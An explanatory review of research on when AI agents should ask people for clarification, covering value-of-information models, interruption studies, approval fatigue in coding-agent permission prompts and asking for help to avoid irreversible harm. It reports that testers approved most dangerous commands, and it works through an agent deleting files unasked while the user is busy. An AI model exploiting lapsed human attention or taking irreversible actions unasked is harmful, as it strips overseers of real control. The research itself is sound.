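Both robots are playing an assistance game, so a single policy covers cooking and asking. Shah and colleagues contrast this with reward learning, in which the agent first learns a reward function from a person's feedback and then acts on it. A reward-learning agent has to ask about the bins before it has seen the apples, or act without the answer. It also can't start on the crust while the person is out. An agent that can mix questions and actions could still ask everything first, so its best plan is at least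 as good as the reward-learning agent's.

Making the crust first is safe only if the person wants some kind of pie. If she might want a cake, the robot has used up flour on a guess. Here too, the agent needs a complete list of possible objectives.

### Asking where the objectives part ways

A robot can apply this idea without planning the whole job in advance. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) have a robot decide at every step whether to show a person two possible actions and ask which is better. The robot calculates the value of information for each pair and asks about the highest-value pair only if its value passes a fixed threshold. It learns how to act under many possible objectives before the job starts, so it doesn't have to retrain after an answer.

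To keep the calculation short, the robot scores an action by averaging how well it could do afterwards under each objective. This assumes the robot will know the objective from the next step on. Suppose two destinations share the first stretch of road. The robot should drive straight ahead for either, so it gives asking a value of zero and keeps driving. At the fork, the two objectives require different turns, so the value of asking jumps.

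Myers and colleagues acknowledge that the average is too optimistic when the objectives will conflict later. They also acknowledge an error in the other direction, because the robot values each question as if it could never ask another. They argue that the errors partly cancel, because the robot will usually ask when it reaches the conflict. In a simulated highway, where the objectives differed in things like lane, speed and following distance, a robot using their method scored higher and asked fewer questions than robots that asked at random or when they were most uncertain. A program that knew the true objective answered the questions.

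The argument that the errors cancel depends on a quick reply, and Myers and colleagues assume an instant one. A driver who takes five seconds to choose an exit may answer after the car has passed it.

### Asking before the answer is needed

If a reply takes time, the agent has to ask early enough to use it and decide what to do in the meantime. In 2012 Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, argued that an agent should make these two decisions together. For every question and every plan for the waiting period, they add up:

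value = reward collected before the reply + average value of the agent's position when the reply arrives − cost of asking

The agent computes the middle term using the belief it would hold after each possible answer, and gives less weight to replies that come later. A useful question can lose its value if the agent has already made the relevant decision by the time the answer arrives.

Suppose the folder's user takes three steps' worth of time to reply, and the agent loses 0.2 for each step it spends idle. The agent's 40 percent chance of finding the answer is spread evenly over the five steps of preparation.

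| Steps done before asking | Expected effort for the user | Expected loss from idling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 8.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0 | **8.76** |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 8.68 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 8.64 |

The agent should ask after the second step, so that the reply arrives just as the preparation ends. If the user is busy or has several agents to answer, the reply would take longer, so the agent should ask earlier.

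The result changes if the agent can do something useful while it waits. It could archive the subfolders and delete them later if the user says so. If this loses nothing, the agent can ask after the fifth step and get the full 9.0. If the folder may hold confidential records, archiving is dangerous, so the agent has to leave the files alone and ask sooner.

Cohn and colleagues tested their method on an agent that builds a machine from three components. Each component can be one of three types, and the agent cannot change its choice later. It doesn't know which types the user prefers, and it receives a penalty of 0.2 for every step until the machine is finished. It may ask the user one question at the start, such as which type she would pick for a given component. The question itself carries no penalty, but the reply comes two steps later. The job takes at least six steps.

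The agent that planned its question and its waiting period together did best over 180 trials. It asked about a component it was unsure of and worked on the others while it waited. An agent that kept to its original order of work came second, because it sometimes had to skip the most useful question when it would have fixed that component before the reply arrived. An agent that never asked came third. The agent that always stopped to wait for a reply did worst, because the two idle steps lost it more than the best question gained.

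The ranking depends on the numbers, and a smaller penalty for delay or a greater loss from a wrong component would favour stopping. But the experiment shows that stopping to ask whenever in doubt can be worse than never asking, even when the questions themselves carry no penalty and the answers are always true.

Planning this way takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to evaluate every belief it might hold in every position it might reach. Cohn and colleagues cut the computing time to about 30 percent of the original by grouping similar beliefs. In their problem, planning with 20 groups worked nearly as well as planning with all 382 beliefs.

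### When every look at the reward has a price

The kitchen robot needs each answer only once, but a job in which the agent can reuse an answer favours asking at the start. Suppose the agent clears a similar folder every Friday for ten weeks, one answer applies to every folder, and the agent will learn nothing unless it asks. If the answer is worth 2.6 each week, getting it on the first Friday is worth 26 in total, compared with 23.4 on the second and 2.6 on the last. If answering takes the user effort worth 5, the agent should ask in the first week, because waiting loses a week's benefit without saving her any effort.

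Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study the general form of this situation in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a 2016 workshop. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward after every action. In *active reinforcement learning*, it still earns the reward but sees it only if it accepts a fixed penalty c. A clinical trial is one example, because researchers may need expensive medical tests to find out how well a treatment worked.

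The simplest version is a *bandit problem*, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions with unknown average rewards. Krueger and colleagues show that, if the agent must give up some reward each time it observes what an action earned, it should observe for a number of rounds and then stop for good. After a round without observing, the agent knows no more than before and has fewer rounds left in which to use what it learns, so if observing wasn't worthwhile in that round, it cannot become worthwhile later.

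Deciding when to stop is hard. As with questions, an agent that looks only one observation ahead stops too soon. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate m, the number of observations in a row that it would take to change the agent's mind. The agent keeps paying while:

c × m < α × (expected loss from settling on the best-looking action now)

The designer sets α. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with penalties of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the others, but it was more robust to changes in the penalty.

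When actions also move the agent between states, observing the reward in some states is never worth the penalty for looking. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so a player gains nothing by learning how good that position is. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a long corridor that splits into two branches at the end. The agent walks the corridor whichever branch it chooses, so it should observe the reward only at the ends of the branches. It can also explore without penalty to learn where its actions lead, and it is sometimes best to finish exploring before observing any rewards. For the same reason, the kitchen robot inspects the apples before asking about the bins.

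If the number of questions is limited, the agent has another reason to hold one back, since asking now leaves it with one fewer for later. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a separate program to decide when a language-model agent should use its limited requests for help. They score recorded runs to find the best moments for help and train the program on the results. The help is a stronger model or more computing time, so the method does not account for the effort a person would spend answering.

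### Measuring how fast an answer loses its value

This theory predicts that timing matters, but not how quickly real agents become committed. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, five employees of the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tried to measure this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a preprint from May 2026.

They start with a bound. Let C(t) be the commitment at time t. Then:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − C(t))

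They measure C(t) as the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this definition gives the wrong bound. When the folder agent has deleted three of its ten subfolders, it has taken eight actions, including five steps of preparation, and only the three deletions depended on the missing answer. C is then 3/8, so an answer should be worth at most 1.63. But it is worth 1.82, because seven subfolders remain. If the agent had skipped the preparation, C would be 1 and the bound would be zero, although the answer would be worth just as much. The formula gives the right figure if C is the share of the subfolders that have been permanently deleted, here 0.3. An action can also depend on a guess and still be reversible. If the agent had archived the three subfolders instead of deleting them, an answer would still have its full value.

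Gulati and colleagues used the bound mainly to predict the shape of the decline. They expected a missing goal to cause harm early, because the goal affects nearly everything an agent does, but expected information about inputs, such as which database to use, to lose its value gradually.

To test this, they took 84 tasks from which other researchers had removed part of the instructions, either a goal, an input, a constraint or some background context. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short jobs with software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

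Each model attempted each task three times under seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition, the model had the full instructions. In another, it never got the missing piece. In the other five, the user sent the missing piece after the model had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions it needed with full instructions. The models couldn't ask questions in these runs, so the results measure how much an answer helps, not whether the agent would ask for it.

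The table gives the share of task-and-model pairs that succeeded at least once in three attempts. This is a generous measure, since most users want the job done right the first time.

| Benchmark and missing piece (pairs) | Never supplied | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
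| MCP-Atlas, constraint (23) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MCP-Atlas, context (5) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint (15) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
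| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context (12) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The clearest result is in the first row. Agents given the goal 10 percent of the way through a task did almost as well as those with full instructions, but by 70 percent the goal no longer helped. These tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so "10 percent" means after the first action, or after the second in the longest tasks. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but the instructions left out the file format, CSV, and the models chose JSON. When they learned the format at 50 percent, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. By 90 percent, all three had finished in the wrong format.

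A JSON file can easily be converted, so this mistake is much easier to undo than deleting a contract. The late answer didn't help because the agents didn't go back and repair their work. An agent that was better at revising would lose less by asking late.

Gulati and colleagues also measured what share of the actions taken before each message did not appear in runs with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany this share rose from 0 at the 10 percent mark to 22 percent at the 90 percent mark. On MCP-Atlas it was already 38 percent at the earliest mark and rose to 53 percent. The office jobs in TheAgentCompany tend to begin with steps that are needed whatever the objective, such as opening a browser and finding the right page, while the short tool jobs in MCP-Atlas have few such steps. These figures overstate the wasted work, because an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn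 something useful on the way.

### Do goals and inputs really differ?

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of the work, while clarifying an input keeps its value until about 50 percent. The MCP-Atlas figures don't support this contrast. Success is 0.40 higher with full instructions than with the goal missing, and 0.24 higher than with an input missing. The table below shows how much of each gain remained when the agent got the answer later.

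| Answer supplied at | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 54% |
| 30% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% |

Answers about inputs initially lost their value at least as quickly as answers about goals. The supposed window for asking about inputs, up to 50 percent of the way through a task, is based on a difference of 0.03, or about one pair in 28. Gulati and colleagues also looked for the latest point at which an answer still helped by a statistically significant margin. They found one, at 30 percent, for goals and constraints in tasks that fail without the missing information, but found none for inputs or context.

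They also argue that the timing effects come from the tasks rather than the models, because results for different models were correlated. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only from 0.34 to 0.67 across all benchmarks. These correlations also compare success rates, and two models can struggle with the same tasks without benefiting from an answer at the same point. TheAgentCompany had the strongest correlations and almost no effect of timing, which suggests that task difficulty explains much of the correlation.

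### Is a late answer worse than none?

The preprint's abstract makes the stronger claim that any answer supplied after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. If this were true, an agent that had not asked by the midpoint should not ask at all. But of the table's 22 results for answers supplied 70 or 90 percent of the way through, success was lower than without an answer in six, equal in four and higher in twelve.

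All eight late results on SWE-Bench Pro were higher. Supplying the goal 90 percent of the way through the task still gave 0.71, compared with 0.46 without it. That is about two-thirds of the gain from full instructions. Late inputs and constraints kept roughly half of their gain or more. Programmers can rewrite code until they deliver it, so late answers may help more in programming than in jobs where each step uses something up.

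SWE-Bench Pro may also make late answers look better than they are. Some of its tasks take only one action with full instructions, so for those tasks the message arrived after the first action in all five conditions. Several results were also higher than those with full instructions, such as 1.00 against 0.83 for inputs. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance and to the message itself, which may draw more attention than the same words in a long set of instructions.

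The evidence for harm is weak. Two of the six lower results are 0.39 against 0.40. The largest drop, from 0.60 to 0.40, reflects a single pair out of five. The most serious case is inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90 percent, with 0.25 against 0.33, but Gulati and colleagues tested whether answers helped, not whether they did harm. They do describe one way harm could happen. Agents that learned halfway through a budget report that the figures should be in thousands tried to rescale what they had written, and sometimes introduced rounding errors.

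Elsewhere in the preprint, Gulati and colleagues write that "earlier is always better", which their abstract sets out to challenge. Their sample sizes are also inconsistent. They tested three models on 18 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and state that they counted each task-model pair only once, which allows at most 54 pairs, but the counts in their table add up to 88. For TheAgentCompany, the counts add up to 130, when at most 90 are possible. Until the data are public, small differences between cells deserve little weight. The drop for goals on MCP-Atlas, from 14 successful pairs out of 18 to 9 and then 7, is large enough to take seriously, though only for short jobs of that kind.

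### When models choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each on seven TheAgentCompany tasks. In these 300 sessions, the models could ask a simulated user for the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way through | 3% |
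| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – | not reported |

These rates probably overstate how often the models would ask in ordinary use. Gulati and colleagues told them in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for any missing details, though Gemini 3 Flash still never asked.

GPT-5.2 asked in about half of the sessions. Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier", but that rate is not obviously too high, because every session had something missing. They also say no model asked within the best window for any kind of information, but in the body of the preprint they place GPT-5.2's average of 43 percent inside their window for inputs.

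The paper judges that the models asked about goals too late, because the best time to ask was 10 percent of the way through the task. That figure comes from MCP-Atlas, but the 300 sessions used TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early did not help. For inputs on TheAgentCompany, the success rate was highest when they were supplied 50 percent of the way through, close to when the models asked. The sessions show that two models tended to wait until nearly halfway through the task, but they don't show that waiting hurt the results.

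Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 even though it asked later and less often. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of its questions might explain this, but they also describe GPT-5.2's questions as more specific, such as whether to use fiscal-year or calendar-year figures. The models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from their questions and how much from their skill at office work.

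## What changes when the person answering is busy?

The effort worth 1 that the folder's user puts into an answer has three parts. She has to notice the message (*notification*), leave her own work and later find her place again (*interruption*), and read the question and reply (*answering time*). *Waiting* takes none of her effort, but it can hold up the job until she replies.

Suppose she loses 0.1 by noticing a message, 0.4 by being interrupted and 0.5 by answering each question, and the agent loses 0.2 for each step it spends idle. If the agent has questions about three folders, she loses 3 if it sends them separately and 0.1 + 0.4 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 if it sends them in one message. If the agent finds an answer itself after she has turned to the message, withdrawing the question spares her only the 0.5 for answering it.

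Interruption is the part of a question's burden that varies most with timing. If she is on a call, it might rise to 2.5, bringing the total burden to 3.1, more than the 2.6 that the answer is worth. But if the call ends after three steps, the agent can stay idle until then, lose 0.6 by waiting, and ask when the total burden is only 1. That still leaves a gain of 1.0. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) applies the same comparison to email alerts, weighing the harm of deferring an alert against the harm of interrupting someone with it.

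### Acting, asking or leaving the user alone

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a 1999 program that estimated the probability that a user reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected value, which meant doing nothing below one probability threshold, acting above a second, higher one, and asking in between.

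For the folder, archiving takes the place of doing nothing. If a question's total burden on the user is c, the agent should ask when the probability that the folder is unwanted is between c/4 and 1 − c/52.

| Cost of a question to the user | Archive below | Delete above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.981 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.962 |
| 3.1 | 0.775 | 0.940 |

At the usual belief of 0.95, the agent asks when the burden of answering is 1 or 2 for her. When she is on a call, the burden is 3.1 and the agent deletes the files without asking. It therefore takes more risk with her files because she is busy.

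Horvitz noted that LookOut's threshold for acting rises with the user's concentration, because an unwanted calendar window disturbs someone who is focused on another task. Deleting a folder disturbs nobody at the time, so the same calculation would not make an agent more cautious about deleting one while the user is on a call. The agent avoids this problem only if it can also archive the files or wait for the call to end.

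Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited, then apologised and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help.

### What interruptions do to people

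In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether some moments are better than others for interrupting someone. Sixteen people edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. A full-screen window interrupted them with a news story, and they had to pick a title for it. Earlier, 25 other people had watched recordings of the tasks and divided the tasks into steps. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments would fall between steps that most people recognised, such as just after a correction, and the worst in the middle of a step, such as while typing the correction.

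Participants rated their annoyance 56 percent higher at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones, their frustration 49 percent higher and their time pressure 55 percent higher. They also rated the program as 43 percent more respectful of their work when it chose the best moments. Ratings were also better at the best moments than at random ones, but with so few people only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, although the software measured this only to the second.

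*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) also found that interruptions did not make people take longer on their main task. In the study, 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering emails while a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Interrupted people spent 20.3 to 20.6 minutes on the emails themselves, compared with 22.8 minutes without interruptions. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly less. But their average stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort.

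If an agent judged its questions by how long the user's own work took, it would conclude from these figures that interrupting her helps. Mark and colleagues also found that questions about the personnel job disrupted people about as much as questions about an office party, so an agent shouldn't assume that a question is less disruptive because it concerns the user's current task. The experiment covered only about 20 minutes of interrupted work at a time, so it can't show whether people get used to interruptions or suffer more from them over a full day.

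### When people stop reading the question

Frequent questions can also make the answers less useful. Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

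An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose the folder's user always approves a deletion she wants but catches a harmful one only at these rates. The question "May I delete this?" is then worth 0.17 × 2.6 = 0.44 early in a session and 0.13 later. Both values are too low to justify an effort of 1. An unnecessary prompt can therefore have another drawback besides the four above, because it makes later prompts less valuable.

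Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Outside the experiment, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent asks them to approve. They may disagree with plans more often than with single commands, but the difference could also arise because people read a question about the whole job more carefully than one about a detail.

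### Several agents and one person

A person who supervises several agents can't answer them all at once, so one agent's question may delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, the agent can search existing records for that information or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until she replies. She is available with probability *a* in each period and answers at most one question per period. A task is complete once the agent has done the work and has the information.

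The aim is to minimise the total penalty. Each unfinished task adds w per period for waiting, and each search adds c. Each question adds κ when the agent sends it, for the notification and interruption together, and each answer adds η for the time spent answering. If the agent finds the information itself, it can withdraw the question, which avoids η but not κ.

### How long to search before asking

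The agent doesn't know whether the records contain what it needs. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds the information if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

Each failed search makes it more likely that the information isn't in the records at all, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with no other work left should search until a certain number of searches have failed and then ask. That number depends on κ, the penalty for submitting a question. In their example, p is 0.6, α and a are 0.5, w and η are 1, and the penalty for each search is 0.1.

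| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Ask now if the fee is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 93.07 |

The agent should ask at once if the fee for asking is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

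Once the agent has asked, it can't recover the fee, so the fee no longer matters. While the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

The term in brackets is what a successful search saves, which is the person's answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. Here the bracketed term equals 3, so the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed. If the fee is low, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits.

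### Why other work can bring a question forward

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask early, since it can use the time while it searches. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. In their example, a single search settles whether the records hold the information, and p is 0.5. The person is again available half the time, a search costs 0.1, and w, κ and η are all 1. Their formulas give these expected costs:

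| Situation | Search first | Ask first | Chance that she answers, under the cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** | 0.75 |
| One unit of other work, no withdrawal | **3.60** | 4.00 | 0.50 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, but an agent with one unit of work should ask first. If the person is available, she answers while the agent does its work, and the task is complete after one period. If she isn't, the agent searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. She avoids answering only if she is unavailable at first and the search succeeds, so she answers with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

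Asking first is better because the agent can work while the person answers but not while it searches. The folder agent, by contrast, gained by doing some preparation before it asked, because the preparation might reveal the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, ordinary work reveals nothing about the missing information.

### Withdrawing a question can mean more questions

In the last row of the table, the agent has to stop searching once it asks, so it should search first to keep the chance of finding the information itself. If it can keep searching and withdraw its question, asking early becomes the better plan. The total cost falls from 3.60 to 3.55, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Faster completion lowers the total by 0.75 and fewer searches lower it by 0.05, while the extra questions and answers raise it by 0.75.

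The person's share of the cost, counting both questions and answers, rises from 1.00 to 1.75, while the total cost falls by 0.05. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether one period of delay matters as much as one answer from her, as the example assumes.

In this example, both effects occur only when p is in a narrow range around 0.5. Wang and colleagues examined many settings in which the agent could search repeatedly. An extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88 percent of these settings. Withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of them. A designer who judges an agent only by how seldom it asks could therefore reject a feature that lowers the total cost.

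### Which question should she answer first?

Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no score that depends only on the task itself, such as one based on its urgency, always gives the right order for answering them. Their proof uses three tasks with no other work left.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
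| C | 0.5 | 0 |

The person is always available. Each task allows at most one useful search, which costs 0.01, and each question costs 0.10 to send and answer.

Suppose first that only A and B are waiting. If she answers A while B's agent searches, the first period costs 5 in delay and 0.11 in fees. With probability 0.9, B still needs her, which costs another 1.1, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.100. If she answers B while A's agent searches, the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.1 = 6.135, so she should answer A first.

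If there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should answer B first, at a cost of 7.360, rather than A first, at a cost of 7.650. A's agent will probably find its own answer if she starts with B, which leaves her free for C. If she starts with A, the search for B will probably fail, and she will have to resolve both B and C.

A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can rank A above B in the first case and B above A in the second. The same objection applies if each agent calculates the value of information for its own question and the person answers the question with the highest value.

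### Putting a price on shared attention

The exact solution has to cover every combination of states that the tasks could be in, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' *Pairwise Coordination Policy* solves only small problems exactly. It calculates the cost of each task as if that task had the person to itself, and the cost of each pair of tasks that share her. For each pair, it then calculates:

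price of sharing = cost of the pair − cost of the first task alone − cost of the second task alone

Suppose the person is available half the time and two tasks need only her answer. Each period of delay loses 4 units of value on one task and 1 on the other. She should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her time loses an average of 2 units.

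The policy estimates the cost of a larger set of tasks by adding the cost of each task alone and the extra cost of each pair. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. In the example with A, B and C, any answer leaves at most two such tasks, and the policy correctly starts with B. Wang and colleagues prove that once no search can succeed any more, the policy costs at most twice the optimum. They have no unconditional guarantee of this kind while searches can still help.

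The policy was tested on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, small enough that the best possible result could be computed. "Plan each task alone" chooses carefully for each task but ignores the delay that its question causes the others. "Always ask" never searches. "Search once, then ask" finishes the other work before it searches or asks.

| Rule | Average cost above optimum | Largest gap | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
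|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
| Plan each task alone | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31 percent come mostly from better planning within each task, since planning each task separately gets within 1.24 percent of the optimum on average. Coordination matters more when more agents share the person. In simulations, the pairwise policy's advantage over planning each task separately grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. Agents that ignore each other search too little, because they don't count the benefit of leaving the person free for other agents.

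Wang and colleagues also ran a case study with a language model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a time limit it hadn't been told. It could search a packet of documents full of outdated or irrelevant limits, or ask a scripted person. The model made all 640 supplier choices correctly, but the policies, not the model, decided when to ask.

The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in three of the four settings and tied for lowest in the other. It helped most when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were costly, with an average saving of 11.2 percent over planning each task alone. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the standard deviation of this saving was 27.2 percent. The model had predicted a saving of 9.4 percent, which makes the result more credible than ten sets of tasks alone would.

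### What the model assumes

The policy requires the probabilities that a search will succeed and that the person will be available. Wang and colleagues tested it with incorrect probabilities on 144 sets of four tasks. The average gap to the optimum rose from 0.10 percent to at most 0.74 percent, but the largest single gap was 10.26 percent. When the estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, planning each task separately worked better than the policy.

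The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, though a person may misunderstand a question and a record may be out of date. It lets the person answer only one question per period and treats her availability in each period as independent of the period before. People often answer several questions in one sitting, so an agent may do better to have its questions ready when the person next checks in.

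The penalty for asking a question stays the same no matter how many questions the person has already received or what she is doing. The interruption studies suggest that the timing of a question matters, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people pay less attention to the fiftieth question than to the first. A policy that ignores these effects could ask too often.

The agents in the model also never act on a guess. They can't finish a task until they have the missing information, so the model can't compare asking with archiving a folder on a guess and correcting any mistake later. Wang and colleagues suggest adding an action that lets an agent guess and risk having to redo the work. The folder agent would also need a penalty for mistakes that can't be repaired.

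## Can asking for help guarantee that an agent avoids irreversible harm?

An agent that maximises expected reward deletes files it thinks are 95 percent likely to be unwanted when the folder's user is too busy to answer questions. If it does this routinely, it destroys files somebody needs in about one folder in 20. A guarantee against irreversible harm would have to limit the chance of even one such mistake across all the folders in a job.

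Trial and error can't guarantee that an agent avoids irreversible harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. It can't ignore either action, because it might lead to the high reward, and it can't safely test either.

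Most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, so the usual goal is for the average loss per step to approach zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps does well by this standard. But if each mistake has a 10 percent chance of causing permanent disaster, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

Asking for help after a mistake is enough only if a person can undo the mistake. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built an agent that learns to recognise and avoid states it can't leave by itself, and calls for help if it enters one. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off a table may need a person to pick the object up. If the folder agent deletes the only copy of a contract, nobody can restore it, so the agent has to ask before it acts.

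The guarantee also has to limit how many questions the agent asks. An agent that asks about every folder is as safe as the person answering, but it saves that person very little work.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out a model that covers both harm and questions. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. Let μₜ be the chance that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product:

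chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks compound quickly over many steps. If an agent has a 0.999 chance of avoiding irreversible harm at each step, it has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it through 1,000 steps, compared with 99 percent if the chance at each step is 0.99999.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as the job's length, T, grows. The agent adjusts its caution to T, so this goal compares long jobs with short ones. It doesn't mean that the accumulated risk falls as a single job goes on.

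The agent never observes μₜ, just as people in real life see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore learns only from the mentor's actions, and it inherits the mentor's faults. If the mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent can have low regret and still be just as dangerous. Plaut and his co-authors suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use such an agent.

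### Transferring knowledge between similar situations

An agent that asks only occasionally has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that this works when the situations are similar, which they call *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. For any two situations x and x′, they assume:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

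If L is 0.5 and two folders are 0.01 apart, copying the mentor's choice from one to the other adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe.

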